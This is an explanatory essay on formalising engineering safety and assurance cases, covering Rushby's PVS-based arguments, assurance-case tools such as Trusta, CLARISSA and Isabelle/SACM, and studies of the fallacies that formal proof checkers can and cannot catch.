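The function `allhazards` returns a set of hazards, and no axiom describes how anyone arrived at that set. Rushby considered using a predicate `ishazard` instead, which would pick out the real hazards from all potential ones. He thinks the two versions are almost equivalent as logic, but objects that the predicate implies an objective, external set of potential hazards for engineers to sort through. In practice, engineers search with checklists and structured methods, and then use judgement. Leaving `allhazards` uninterpreted keeps the search and the judgement in the hazard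 document, for people to assess.

The drawback is that the prover cannot check whether the hazard list is complete. If somebody signed off a hazard-list axiom that named only H1, the proof of safety would be shorter, because lines 2 to 12 and everything about H3 would be unnecessary. Leaving out a hazard makes safety easier to prove, so the proof depends heavily on the quality of that one sign-off.

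Rushby proposes formalising only part of a safety case. He expects human review to be needed for the parts that are probabilistic, enumerate an imperfectly known set, or appeal to expert judgement or past experience. He also sees little value in formalising an argument unless a prover can check it automatically, which he expects to be feasible because he thinks safety arguments are large but simple.

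Software can replace some of the engineers' judgement. A program that explores every state of a design might verify that H1 can never arise. Similar software might find the combinations of events that lead to H2, leaving the engineers to estimate how likely those events are. Listing the hazards is one of eight tactics for arguing safety that researchers at Adelard had identified by 2010. Rushby is less sure about the others, and he left open whether each tactic could be formalised effectively.

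### Axioms and rules compared

Rushby writes all his assumptions as axioms, including the ones he calls "proof rules". In the 2013 version, he uses the keyword POSTULATE for premises justified by evidence and AXIOM for those that represent reasoning. PVS treats the two words as synonyms, so the distinction only helps human readers.

He could instead have added a rule to the calculus. For the hazard sign-off, let A be `good_doc(hazard_doc)` and B be `allhazards(system) = {H1, H2, H3}`. The assumption can be written as the axiom A → B, or as a rule that allows B to be written once A is an established line of the proof. If the reviewers have signed off, both forms produce B, and the rest of the proof is the same.

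The axiom is more useful before the sign-off. If every other approval is in place, the developers can assume A, derive B and then `safe(system)`, and conclude that if the hazard analysis is good, the system is safe. They then know that only one approval is outstanding. The rule does not permit this derivation, because A has only been assumed.

The axiom A → B also lets us infer that A is false when B is false. If an engineer discovers H4, then B is false, so A is false too and the hazard analysis was not good. The rule only lets us infer B from A, so discovering H4 yields no conclusion about the document.

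These differences depend on the restriction to established lines. If the calculus allows the rule on suppositions, anyone can assume A, apply the rule to get B, and conclude A → B, so the rule is as strong as the axiom. Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, needs the restriction for its rule that if a statement is proved, we can infer that it is necessary. Without the restriction, someone could suppose that it is raining, infer that it is necessarily raining, and conclude that if it is raining, it is necessarily raining.

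For sign-offs, the choice depends on what `good_doc` means. Rushby intends it to mean that the reviewers agree the document does establish its claim. A new hazard shows that the document does not, so the backward inference from H4 is correct. If `good_doc` meant only that a reviewer had signed the document, the axiom would be wrong, because the same inference would conclude that nobody had signed.

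A company that wanted to record only signatures might prefer the rule. It would then amount to an office policy of proceeding with this list of hazards once the reviewer signs. The list could still be false even if the signature were genuine.

### Contradictory axioms

The discovery of H4 causes a worse problem if somebody adds an axiom that H4 is in the hazard set but forgets to withdraw the old sign-off. The hazard-list axiom still implies that the set contains only H1, H2 and H3, so the axioms now imply both that H4 is in the set and that it is not.

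P implies "P or the system is safe", because an "or" statement is true whenever at least one side is. Since P is also false, the other side must be true, so the system is safe. This proof uses no fault tree or formal verification. The same steps would prove that the system is unsafe, and a proof checker would accept both proofs.

One way to guard against contradictory axioms is to restrict their form. Rushby points out in his 2015 report that Horn clauses, which have the form "if A and B and so on, then C", cannot contradict each other if none contains a negation, because they are all true under an interpretation in which every predicate is true of everything. Arithmetic removes this protection. If one chapter sets the limit for catastrophic hazards at one in a million and another sets it at one in a hundred thousand, it follows that 1 = 10, although neither axiom contains a negation.

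Experts have missed contradictions in their axioms. Rushby (1999), in *Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms*, presented a machine-checked proof about fault-tolerant systems that run to a fixed schedule. Pike (2006), in *A note on inconsistent axioms in Rushby's "systematic formal verification"*, reported that some of its axioms were inconsistent and gave corrections that he had checked in PVS. Pike said in a talk that he had added his own axioms to Rushby's and worried that he had introduced a contradiction, so he looked for a model, meaning an interpretation that makes all the axioms true. He could not find one, and he took a long time to realise that three of Rushby's four original assumptions about the system were already inconsistent.

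César Muñoz of NASA, in *Theory Interpretations*, shows how harmless such an axiom can look. His example comes from a much-cited 1999 paper in which Pike had found an inconsistency, almost certainly this one. A clock C converts each moment of real time into a whole number, and the axiom is that a later moment always has a higher reading (if x < y, then C(x) < C(y)). No clock can satisfy this, because there are infinitely many moments between noon and one o'clock but only finitely many whole numbers between the clock's readings at those times. If the second < is changed to ≤, the axiom has a model, because the function that rounds each time down to the nearest whole number satisfies it.

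Axioms that have a model are consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true in a model. Owre and Shankar's *Theory Interpretations in PVS* describes a mechanism in PVS for showing consistency this way. The user supplies a meaning for each uninterpreted name, and PVS generates a proof obligation for each axiom under those meanings. If the user can prove all the obligations, the axioms are consistent, provided that PVS's own logic is consistent.

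A model can show that axioms are consistent without resembling their intended subject. In *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, Rushby (2013) formalises an eleventh-century proof that God exists, using three axioms: there is a being than which none is greater, something really exists, and whatever really exists is greater than whatever does not. His model consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. He interprets "greater than" as "less than", and "really exists" as "is less than 4". The greatest being is then 0, and all three axioms are true. The model proves that the axioms do not contradict each other, but it gives no reason to believe them.

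It is just as easy to construct a model of the control-system axioms in the table. In this model, every document is good, every hazard is catastrophic, every fault-tree figure is zero, and every required and achieved integrity level is 5. The hazards are H1, H2 and H3, the system handles all of them, the claim is appropriate, and the system is safe. Every axiom is then true, whatever the real control system is like. If somebody adds H4 and leaves the old sign-off in place, no model exists, because no set can equal {H1, H2, H3} and also contain H4. An earlier consistency check therefore does not cover later changes. In his small 2013 example, Rushby could see by inspection that the premises stayed consistent as he changed them, but he wanted a machine to check larger cases.

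## What do the software tools check, and what do they leave to people?

PVS could check Rushby's control-system proof because he had translated the whole argument into logic. Few assurance-case tools require a full translation. Some only check how the boxes of a diagram connect. Others check formulas that authors attach to the boxes, or link English sentences to theorems. Writing more of the argument in logic lets a machine check more of it, but somebody then has to compare more formulas with the original English.

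### Diagram checkers

*SmartGSN* (2024) describes a range of tools, from simple drawing programs to platforms that trace links between elements and check the types of their contents. AdvoCATE, from NASA, is a graphical tool for GSN cases. Its checks rest on a formal definition of a well-formed argument, which covers the boxes and the arrows between them (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2021, *Integration of formal proof into unified assurance cases with Isabelle/SACM*). Such rules can forbid a loop in which two goals support each other, but they do not check the meaning of the text in the boxes.

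*Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), which presents AdvoCATE, says a safety case should show that processes exist to monitor how well the risk controls work. A diagram checker can confirm that this claim has evidence beneath it, but a person still has to read the monitoring records.

AdvoCATE can also fill in patterns, which are argument templates with blanks. Denney and Pai, who work on the tool, wrote one for formal verification. Its top claim is that some part of the system meets a requirement, and three claims support it:

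- The formal model of that part is valid.
- The formal version of the requirement captures what the requirement means.
- The model satisfies the formal version.

A prover can determine only whether the model satisfies the formal version of the requirement. People have to review the model and the translation of the requirement into that formal version, whichever prover they use.

### Constraint solvers

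Chen, Deng and Du (2023) describe Trusta, a desktop program that attaches a formula to each claim. It first reduces a case to a tree of claims and evidence. GSN's contexts, assumptions, justifications and strategies become written descriptions on the nodes, so an assumption affects the automatic reasoning only if someone also puts it into a formula.

The tree's skeleton consists of rules in Prolog, a logic-programming language. The rule `C :- C1, C2.` means that C holds if C1 and C2 both hold. In the 2025 journal version, Chen and colleagues list four common kinds of formula: logical relations, arithmetic, abstract sets and concrete sets. Each node's type determines which program evaluates its formula. For instance, the solver MONA handles abstract sets, and ordinary Python code handles concrete ones.

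Suppose an author claims that a warehouse vehicle stops within 3 metres (d ≤ 3). The sub-claims are that it travels at most 1 metre before the brakes engage (r ≤ 1) and at most 1.5 metres afterwards (b ≤ 1.5). A solver looks for numbers that satisfy the sub-claims but violate the claim. It finds r = 1, b = 1 and d = 10, because the author hasn't stated how d relates to r and b. Once the author adds d = r + b, no such numbers exist, since d can be at most 2.5. Trusta uses counterexamples like this one in its error reports. Chen and colleagues say that in several industrial case studies, Trusta quickly found subtle problems that manual inspection usually misses.

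Trusta lets an author represent an obvious or abstract claim as a Boolean value (true or false) instead of a detailed formula. If "the vehicle is acceptably safe" is represented this way, the solver can derive it only because the author wrote a rule permitting the step. The derivation can still be checked, but any doubt about the step is now doubt about whether the rule is correct. The upper levels of a safety case are likely to use Boolean claims like this, since few people could write a constraint for "acceptably safe".

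A language model can suggest sub-claims and translate English into constraints, and users review and correct its suggestions. In the 2023 tests of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2, the generated cases were 50% to 80% similar to human-written ones. Those models are now several generations old, and similarity to a human-written case is a weak measure of whether the argument is correct.

### Logic programs that reason from absence

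CLARISSA is a suite of tools from a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It supports Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which authors record defeaters, meaning doubts that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. Murugesan argues in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* that existing tools automate the structure of a case but cannot fully assess whether the argument is coherent and correct. CLARISSA therefore translates a case into logical predicates, along with specifications of what its terms mean, and analyses them with s(CASP), an answer set programming system.

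In answer set programming, a program can treat "not p" as true because it cannot derive p. For example, a rule might let a claim stand if evidence supports it and it has no unanswered defeater. If nobody has recorded a defeater, the program treats the claim as having none. First-order logic does not permit this inference, so anyone using it would need an extra axiom, much as Rushby needed one to state that H1, H2 and H3 were the only hazards.

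The advantage is that new evidence can remove a conclusion. If an engineer records a new defeater, the program can no longer derive that the claim stands. In first-order logic, adding an axiom never removes a theorem, which is why H4 contradicted the old hazard sign-off instead of cancelling it. But inferring that a claim stands because no defeater is recorded is only as reliable as the search for objections, and the program treats a claim that nobody examined the same as one that people examined without finding any.

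### Generating a case from reusable theories

Another CLARISSA tool, the Synthesis Assistant, builds the argument. The user supplies a top-level claim, a definition of the system's structure, the evidence, possible defeaters and a set of theories (Bloomfield 2025, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*). A theory describes its claims as triples of subject, property and object, such as "the system meets the tender requirements". It also contains rules for splitting claims. For example, one rule splits a claim about requirements into one about functional requirements (what the system does) and one about non-functional requirements, such as speed or reliability.

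The program uses these inputs to generate a structure of claims, arguments and evidence, which it summarises as a diagram and text. It can report evidence or components that the case never uses. It can also generate every case that satisfies a given constraint, so a user can choose the cheapest.

The formal versions are in HiLog, a language with higher-order syntax and first-order semantics. In first-order logic, a variable can stand for a system, as in `safe(x)`, but not for a property, as in `X(sys)`. HiLog allows both. However, it treats properties as individuals, each associated with the set of things that have that property. "Every property" therefore covers only the sets associated with some individual, whereas in second-order logic under its standard interpretation it covers every possible set. This restriction should matter little for the Synthesis Assistant, since its theories concern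 relations that are already named, such as `meets`.

Bloomfield expects reviewers to spend their time on the theories, whether they apply to the system, and whether the tools are trustworthy. He calls the rest "knitting". This resembles Rushby's hope that engineers could review a general tactic once and reuse it. Reuse also means that a mistake in a theory can spread to every case that uses it. For example, if the rule for splitting requirements leaves out a category, every case that uses the rule will leave it out too.

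Synthesis needs claims in logical form, but most real claims are English sentences. Bloomfield tested whether a language model, Gemini Pro, could translate 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases into Prolog triples, which are simpler than the HiLog theories. The model then turned each triple back into English for comparison with the original. The two versions matched directly for 101 claims and had the same meaning with minor differences for 148. For the other 36, about 13%, the translation altered or lost some of the meaning.

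Many of the losses were qualifiers. The phrase "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities", and another claim lost a clause explaining that something was necessary for safe operation. The model also added verbs to phrases that had none. Bloomfield warns that translating back into English can hide this kind of error. If the model turns "Threat assessment by system architecture" into a claim that the assessment is adequate, the return translation will also include "adequate". The original has no verb to check this against, and its author may have meant only that somebody had performed the assessment.

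Bloomfield concludes that language models can help formalise claims but are not a complete solution, and that simple triples cannot express complex claims. He also suggests that a claim that is hard to formalise may itself need attention. The experiment translated only separate claims, so it did not test whether a model can formalise the reasoning that connects them.

Bloomfield (2026) returned to synthesis in *Understanding*, raising several doubts but reporting no new measurements. Reusable theories may not exist for a given field, and checking one may take as much understanding as reviewing the case directly. Language models may produce plausible structures with errors that reviewers struggle to detect. Reviewers who receive a finished case may also miss the insights they would have had while discussing it, and a coherent case may no longer match how the system operates in practice. He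 proposes giving reviewers plausible but flawed output, or removing the automated help, to test whether they can still defend the argument.

### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant such as Agda, an assurance argument can be a formal object. Takeyama and Kinoshita's theory-and-proof framework is the basis of the Agda version of D-Case, a Japanese method for assurance cases. In Agda, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. A step from claims A and B to claim C is a function that takes proofs of A and B and returns a proof of C. If an author supplies only a proof of A, the result is not yet a proof of C, and the type checker rejects it where one is required.

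Agda and PVS reject a claim that uses an undeclared name. Agda's `postulate` keyword introduces an assumption without a proof, and people still have to judge whether the assumption is true.

### How Isabelle/SACM links a claim to a theorem

Isabelle is a proof assistant for higher-order logic whose files can mix definitions, theorems and ordinary prose. Isabelle/SACM, from the University of York, uses this to put an assurance case in the same document as the proofs that support it. The tool takes its vocabulary from the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an industry standard that unifies GSN and CAE. SACM has classes for claims, for artifacts such as models and test results, and for the relationships between them. Each claim has a status, such as "assumed", "defeated", "needs support" or "axiomatic" (needing no further support).

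Foster and colleagues defined each of these as a class of document element, using an Isabelle extension for structured documents. They put the elements in the layer that manages the text, outside the logic, because otherwise every claim would have had to be a formula, with no room for informal reasoning and explanation.

An author writes the case with commands such as `Claim`, `Inference` and `Evidence`, and Isabelle checks them as the author types. It reports an error if an inference has no conclusion, if a link points to a claim that does not exist, or if an artifact appears where a claim should be. If one element fails, anything that refers to it fails too.

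Linking a claim to a theorem takes three steps.

1. The author proves a theorem in Isabelle, with a name such as `vc1`.
2. The author creates an artifact whose text refers to `vc1`. Isabelle checks that the theorem exists and has a proof.
3. The author uses the `Evidence` command to connect the artifact to the claim.

If a later change to the model breaks the proof, the reference also breaks, and the error shows which part of the case has lost its support. This is an improvement on a hyperlink to a report. But Isabelle does not compare the theorem with the wording of the claim, so every check would pass even if an author attached a proof that x + 1 > x to the claim that the brakes work.

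### The Tokeneer secure-entry system

Foster and colleagues tested Isabelle/SACM on Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure area. The door unlocks after a user presents a card, gives a fingerprint if necessary and removes the card. The company Praxis developed Tokeneer to demonstrate formal methods. Foster and colleagues rebuilt its functional specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 top-level operations, and proved three of the system's six security requirements.

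The hardest of the three to prove was that the door unlocks only for somebody with the right credentials. The proof depends on invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the system does. One invariant is that whenever the system is ready to unlock the door for a user, either the fingerprint has matched or the card has a valid authorisation certificate. The researchers proved for each operation and each invariant that if the invariant holds before the operation runs, it also holds afterwards.

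They then calculated what must be true just before a locked door unlocks. Either a user with permission has just removed the card, or a logged-in administrator has given the override command. Together with the invariants, each condition implies the required credentials, which for the administrator include the guard role.

The original specification lacked the fingerprint invariant. Its developers acknowledged that some invariants were missing, but decided that adding them would take a lot of time and contribute little. Foster and colleagues could do the extra work largely because automated proof had since improved so much.

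They also proved that an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long, and that nobody can change the configuration without an administrator. The English version of the configuration requirement says that an administrator must be logged on, but the formula covers only the case where no administrator's card is present. A card could be present before its owner has logged on. Other invariants probably make this harmless, because they allow administrative operations only when an administrator's role is active. A person still has to notice the difference and decide whether it matters.

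The other three requirements remained unproved. Two concern audit records, and the original project had never formalised them. The third is that the door unlocks automatically only close to a user's permitted hours. Its original formalisation was faulty because the operation in the formula never advances the system's internal clock, so any statement about time staying within limits would be trivially true. Foster and colleagues did not repair it because they would have had to ask the developers what it was intended to mean.

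The three proofs are about the specification, not the program that runs the door. The assurance case cites the proof as evidence for the claim about credentials. A separate claim, that the formula matches the English requirement, is marked "assumed" and still needs human review.

The published case also shows how little Isabelle checks about the reasoning between claims. In the diagram, the verified formula supports the claim that the system meets the requirement. The Isabelle version, as Foster and colleagues describe it, reverses this: the `Inference` command lists the claim about the requirement among the premises and the verified formula as the conclusion. Isabelle raised no error because both ends of the link were claims, as the rules require. If A is the claim about the requirement and B is the formula, a prover checking a derivation would not have accepted "B, and A implies B" as a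 proof of A.

### The underwater vehicle

*Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) applies the tool to part of a case for an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in a pond. The vehicle's safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot and switches between four modes: operator control, normal operation, high caution and collision avoidance. Because distances and velocities are real numbers, the system has infinitely many possible states, so a model checker that explores states one by one cannot handle it directly. A theorem prover handles them symbolically.

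Isabelle had no built-in way to handle physical units, so the researchers added types for them. A length in metres and a time in seconds have different types, and Isabelle rejects any attempt to add them. The paper's formula for when the vehicle will be closest to an obstacle has a denominator that adds a squared distance to a squared velocity. Isabelle would reject that sum under the unit types, so the formula presumably contains a misprint.

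The tools cannot catch every mistake. One requirement lets the controller switch from operator control to normal operation only if the velocity is less than 0.1 metres per second, but the model also permits the switch at exactly 0.1. The units match, so Isabelle reports no error. This exact value could well arise, because the controller recommends a speed of 0.1 in high-caution mode. Somebody has to compare the English requirement with the formula to find the discrepancy.

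Foster and colleagues proved automatically that the operations for finding the nearest obstacles preserve the model's invariants. One invariant is that the nearest obstacle is always in the vehicle's register. They assumed that the sensors supply adequate information, that the register includes the pond's walls, and that considering only the nearest obstacles is enough. If a wall is missing from the register, the theorem is still true, but the vehicle may hit that wall.

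### From requirements to evidence in 2026

In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate more of the steps from a requirement to its evidence. An engineer enters each requirement into a template in restricted English. A program turns it into a formal assertion, and one of three verification tools checks the assertion against a model of the robot's software. FDR checks possible sequences of events, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle proves theorems. Another program then adds the result to the assurance case. If the model changes, everything after the templates can run again automatically.

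Filling in the templates is the only manual step, and it involves most of the interpretation. For example, a robot that searches for dangerous gas must drop a flag when it detects some. In the template, this requirement becomes "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen". The formal version does not mention gas, because `stop` is a message from another part of the software, which analyses the air. The robot could satisfy this formal requirement even if the sensor never detected anything.

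Another requirement is that the robot record an obstacle's location within one time unit. Its formal version requires an odometer reading within one round. An odometer measures how far the robot has travelled, and an engineer has to decide whether that counts as recording where the obstacle is.

### What "never be fully formalised" rules out

Foster and colleagues (2021) write that assurance cases "can never be fully formalised", because formal methods depend on models, which people validate informally. On this view, some premises of a case cannot be formally proved. In Tokeneer, for example, no theorem could establish that the model matches the real door, or that a formula captures what the customer meant.

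The reason Foster and colleagues give still allows a checkable derivation, though it does not settle whether one calculus could capture every valid argument. The Tokeneer case could include the validation claims as axioms, along with a further axiom that the system meets the requirement if the model is valid, the formula is faithful and the model satisfies the formula. Isabelle could then derive the top claim, just as PVS derived `safe(system)` from Rushby's sign-offs, and would have rejected the reversed inference. Foster and colleagues preferred to keep the argument in English so that non-experts could follow it.

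The table compares the tools by what their users write in logic and what people still have to judge.

| Tool | Logic | What the machine checks | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvoCATE | Rules for well-formed diagrams | Whether elements connect in permitted ways | The meaning of every claim, and whether each step is convincing |
| Trusta | First-order logic, with Prolog, Z3 and MONA | Whether the formulas for sub-claims imply the formula for the claim above | The translation into formulas, and any claim left as a bare true or false |
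| CLARISSA with s(CASP) | Answer set programming | Queries about the meaning of claims and about recorded defeaters | The specifications of terms, and whether the search for defeaters was thorough |
| Synthesis Assistant | HiLog | It builds the case from theories and reports unused evidence and components | Whether the theories are correct and apply to the system |
| PVS | Higher-order logic | Every step of the derivation | The axioms and the sign-offs |
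| D-Case in Agda | Dependent type theory | Declarations, types and every step of the proof | The postulates, and whether the declarations fit the real system |
| Isabelle/SACM | Higher-order logic for theorems, document classes for the argument | Proofs, links and types of elements | The models, the English claims and the steps between them |
| Yan and colleagues' workflow | Process algebra, probabilistic temporal logic and higher-order logic | Whether the software model satisfies each assertion | The entries in the templates, and whether the model matches the robot |

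## Do formal checks catch the mistakes that safety arguments contain?

A machine can check a derivation in seconds, but the check is useful only if safety arguments contain the kind of mistake it detects. In 2015 Graydon looked for evidence that they do and found very little.

He searched four digital libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Google Scholar) for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". When a search returned too many papers to read (40,283 in one case), he looked at only the first 60. He cut the results to 72 papers by reading titles and abstracts, then to 20 by reading the papers themselves. He selected the papers alone, and he acknowledges that more databases or a second researcher might have produced a more complete list. A paper he missed could have contained the evidence he wanted.

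None of the twenty papers gave substantial evidence that formalising an argument helps. Eleven proposed writing all or part of an argument's content in symbolic, deductive logic, but only one of those eleven tried to show that safety arguments contain errors a checker could find. That paper, by Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl on medical devices, relied on *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed three real safety arguments. So the case for mechanical checking depends a good deal on what kinds of mistake that review found.

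### Formal and informal fallacies

A formal fallacy is a mistake in the form of an argument, so it remains visible if someone replaces the words with symbols. An example is "If the system is safe, it passes its tests; it passes its tests; therefore it is safe." This argument has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A", which logicians call affirming the consequent. A sound calculus has no rule that permits this step, so a proof checker would reject it.

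A proof checker would not catch all eight of the formal fallacies that Graydon takes from a textbook. It accepts begging the question, where the conclusion is also a premise, because "C, therefore C" is a valid inference. It also accepts a proof of anything from incompatible premises, as it did after the discovery of hazard H4. Catching these two fallacies takes additional checks, such as a search for circular support or for a model of the axioms.

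An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean or on facts about the world. Arguing from ignorance, for instance, means claiming that something is true because nobody has evidence against it. But in Graydon's example, a householder looks in her garage, sees no car and reasonably concludes that there is none. How far we should trust her conclusion depends on how well she looked. Likewise, "We found no other hazards" has the same form whether the engineers searched for a year or for ten minutes.

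### The Desert Bank

Graydon illustrates the limits of checking with a three-line program in Prolog, the logic-programming language that Trusta also uses.

1. `is_a(desert_bank, bank).` The Desert Bank is a bank.
2. `adjacent(bank, river).` Banks are next to rivers.
3. `adjacent(X, Y) :- is_a(X, Z), adjacent(Z, Y).` If X is a Z, and Zs are next to a Y, then X is next to a Y.

Suppose a user asks Prolog whether the Desert Bank is next to a river. Prolog applies line 3, with the Desert Bank as X and the river as Y. It needs some Z such that the Desert Bank is a Z and Zs are next to a river. Line 1 gives `bank` for Z, and line 2 confirms that banks are next to rivers. Prolog therefore answers yes, although the Desert Bank is a financial company with no river nearby.

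Each line looks true, and Prolog has applied the rule correctly, but "bank" means a company in line 1 and the edge of a river in line 2. This fallacy is called equivocation, and Aristotle identified it in about 350 BCE. Logic guarantees a true conclusion only if each symbol keeps one meaning throughout, and no single meaning of `bank` makes both lines true. Prolog would find no proof if the two meanings had separate symbols, but somebody has to notice the ambiguity first, and nothing in the program's output reveals it.

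A safety argument could go wrong in the same way over the word "stopped". Suppose the engineers who built a vehicle's motor use `stopped` to mean that the motor has no power, but in the safety rules it means that the vehicle is not moving. A machine could then derive that people may approach a vehicle that is still coasting towards them.

### Forty-five mistakes in three safety arguments

Greenwell and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-experts could follow. The first supports a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft. The second concerns an underground store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The third is a study of whether one safety case could cover the whole of EUROCONTROL's airspace. Two reviewers read each argument separately,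 then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies. Their counts add up to 45 fallacies.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Aircraft spacing | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises do not bear on the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | Something necessary is missing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
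| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | A few cases stand in for all of them | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The premises support a different claim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Composition | The parts have a property, so the whole must have it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

One example of wrong reasons is an argument about flight crew training. The claim is that there is enough direct evidence that the training design is valid. Three of the four premises establish only that somebody has specified various aspects of the training, and a bad training programme could also be completely specified.

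Both reviewers noticed the fallacies of composition. The study of the whole airspace argues that flying is safe everywhere because it is safe in each region. It leaves out what happens between regions, such as one controller handing an aircraft over to another.

The total of 45 makes the arguments look worse than they are. Fifteen of the 16 wrong reasons are the same inference, repeated in the aircraft-spacing argument. If we count that inference once, the total falls to 31. Both airspace documents were also preliminary. But the reviewers read only the diagrams in those two, nine pages of one and two of the other, so the full documents may contain more mistakes.

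The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Judging by the counts, both flagged only eight of the 45, partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. In the aircraft-spacing argument, each reviewer marked two ambiguous phrases, and they marked different ones.

### Would a proof checker have found them?

Graydon argues that none of the seven types is strictly formal. Drawing the wrong conclusion comes closest, since a checker rejects any claim that does not follow from the premises. But an author can make the claim follow by adding another premise. Graydon's example is `code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed → meets_deadlines`, which means that if people have reviewed the code and its parts have passed their tests, the program will always finish its tasks on time. This is false, because correct code can be slow, but the derivation is valid once the axiom is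 added.

The wrong reasons about flight training could survive in the same way, as an axiom that a fully specified training programme is valid. A hasty generalisation could become an axiom about every member of a set. A fallacy of composition could become an axiom that an airspace is safe if each of its regions is safe, which a prover would accept even though aircraft cross between regions. Ambiguous language moves into the glossary that explains the symbols. Someone can notice an omission only if they know which evidence matters for the claim.

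A prover might help somewhat with red herrings, because it can list the axioms a proof used, and an irrelevant premise would be missing from that list. This works only if nobody has written a rule that needs the irrelevant premise.

A formal version of the flight-training argument would therefore still contain the mistake, but as an explicit premise that a reviewer could reject, like the side-claim in the seven-day example. The reviewer could reject it even if no machine had checked the derivation.

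Researchers have also tried to automate the search for informal fallacies. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) observed that people review safety arguments by hand, which takes expensive expertise. Language models are a newer option and can at least process the English that a proof checker ignores. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) applies them to GSN cases rewritten as structured prose, using criteria such as whether the wording is unambiguous and whether any premise depends on the conclusion it supports. The paper describes human reviewers as still necessary.

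### Rushby's argument for checking

Rushby had defended mechanical checking in 2010, five years before the survey, mainly because provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments of his own that he considered "either cast iron, or obvious". He also proposed a thought experiment in which a sound safety case is changed slightly so that its conclusion no longer follows, and asked how likely a human reviewer would be to notice.

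In 2013 Rushby distinguished logic doubt, or doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, or doubt about whether our knowledge of the system is accurate and complete. He wants provers to remove logic doubt and leave reviewers with epistemic doubt. He cites Greenwell and colleagues as a reason to distrust human review, because all three arguments they studied contained fallacies and the two reviewers noticed different ones.

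Those results show that reviewers miss many mistakes, but a theorem prover would have missed most of them too. Rushby's experience is also mainly with formal verification, where proofs can be intricate, whereas he describes safety arguments as large but simple.

Formal fallacies may occur in real safety cases. Greenwell and colleagues left them out of their list of common errors because a machine can check a purely deductive argument, but that is a good reason only if someone runs the check. Their reviewers could have flagged formal fallacies and reported none, but three arguments are a small sample, and Graydon says nobody knows how reliably people spot such errors.

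Formalising can also expose a mistake before any prover runs. Rushby noticed the poorly connected paragraph about integrity levels as soon as he started to translate Holloway's example. This gap resembles the omissions in the table. A careful reader might have found it just as quickly without formalising the argument, but it would take an experiment to establish that.

### Five experiments

Graydon proposed five things to measure.

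1. **Finding formal fallacies.** One group of volunteers reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, and another reviews it for both kinds. The difference in time indicates how much work a checker could save. The researchers also count the formal fallacies that people miss.
2. **Effort.** Volunteers translate an informal argument into logic while researchers time them, allowing for practice and previous experience.
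3. **Readership.** Managers, mechanical engineers, safety assessors and others read either a formal or an informal version. The researchers compare how fast they read and how much they understand.
4. **Templates.** Some volunteers fill in an argument pattern by hand and review the result, while others use a tool that checks their entries. The researchers compare the number of defects.
5. **Judging evidence.** Assessors decide whether the evidence is good enough for its purpose, with and without a formal argument. Nobody knows the right answers, but if the assessors disagree widely, some of them must be wrong.

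The experiment on readership matters because formalising could make a system less safe. Operators and maintenance engineers use a safety argument to decide which changes they can make. If formalising makes the argument harder for them to understand, they may cause more problems than the checker prevents.

A brief search for controlled studies of these five questions found none, although some may exist. More recent work has tended to show that a method is feasible. *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) converts informal claims into properties in the proof assistant Lean, splits them into smaller properties and generates proofs that the splits are correct. It applies the method to two safety cases from the literature. *PLACIDUS* (2024) also uses Lean, and demonstrates its method on part of an assurance case for a family of medical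 devices. Neither result shows whether reviewers who use such a method find more mistakes than reviewers who don't.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that 17 of its 19 participants had used structured notations such as GSN. Many liked them, but four participants had negative opinions. One complained that the notation adds unnecessary material to what should be premises and reasoning. These notations still use ordinary English in their boxes, so symbolic formulas would probably put off more readers.

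### The falling cost of formal proofs

As recently as 2023, the slides *Large Scale Assurance* described full formalisation as impractical, citing *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures* (Viger, Salay and colleagues, 2020). Language models have since made part of the work much easier.

Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, tested this on an algorithm that Isabelle uses to print formulas. The algorithm decides which labels can be left out without changing what the formula means when Isabelle reads it back. A human expert and an AI agent each wrote a proof on paper that the algorithm works. The human took about five days. The agent took two hours of computing time, $70 and a day of human review.

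A second agent then translated both proofs into Isabelle. The human's proof became 1,938 lines and cost $139 to translate, and the AI's became 2,071 lines and cost $140. The researchers wrote no Isabelle code themselves. These costs exclude their review time, which they found harder to quantify. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may do better.

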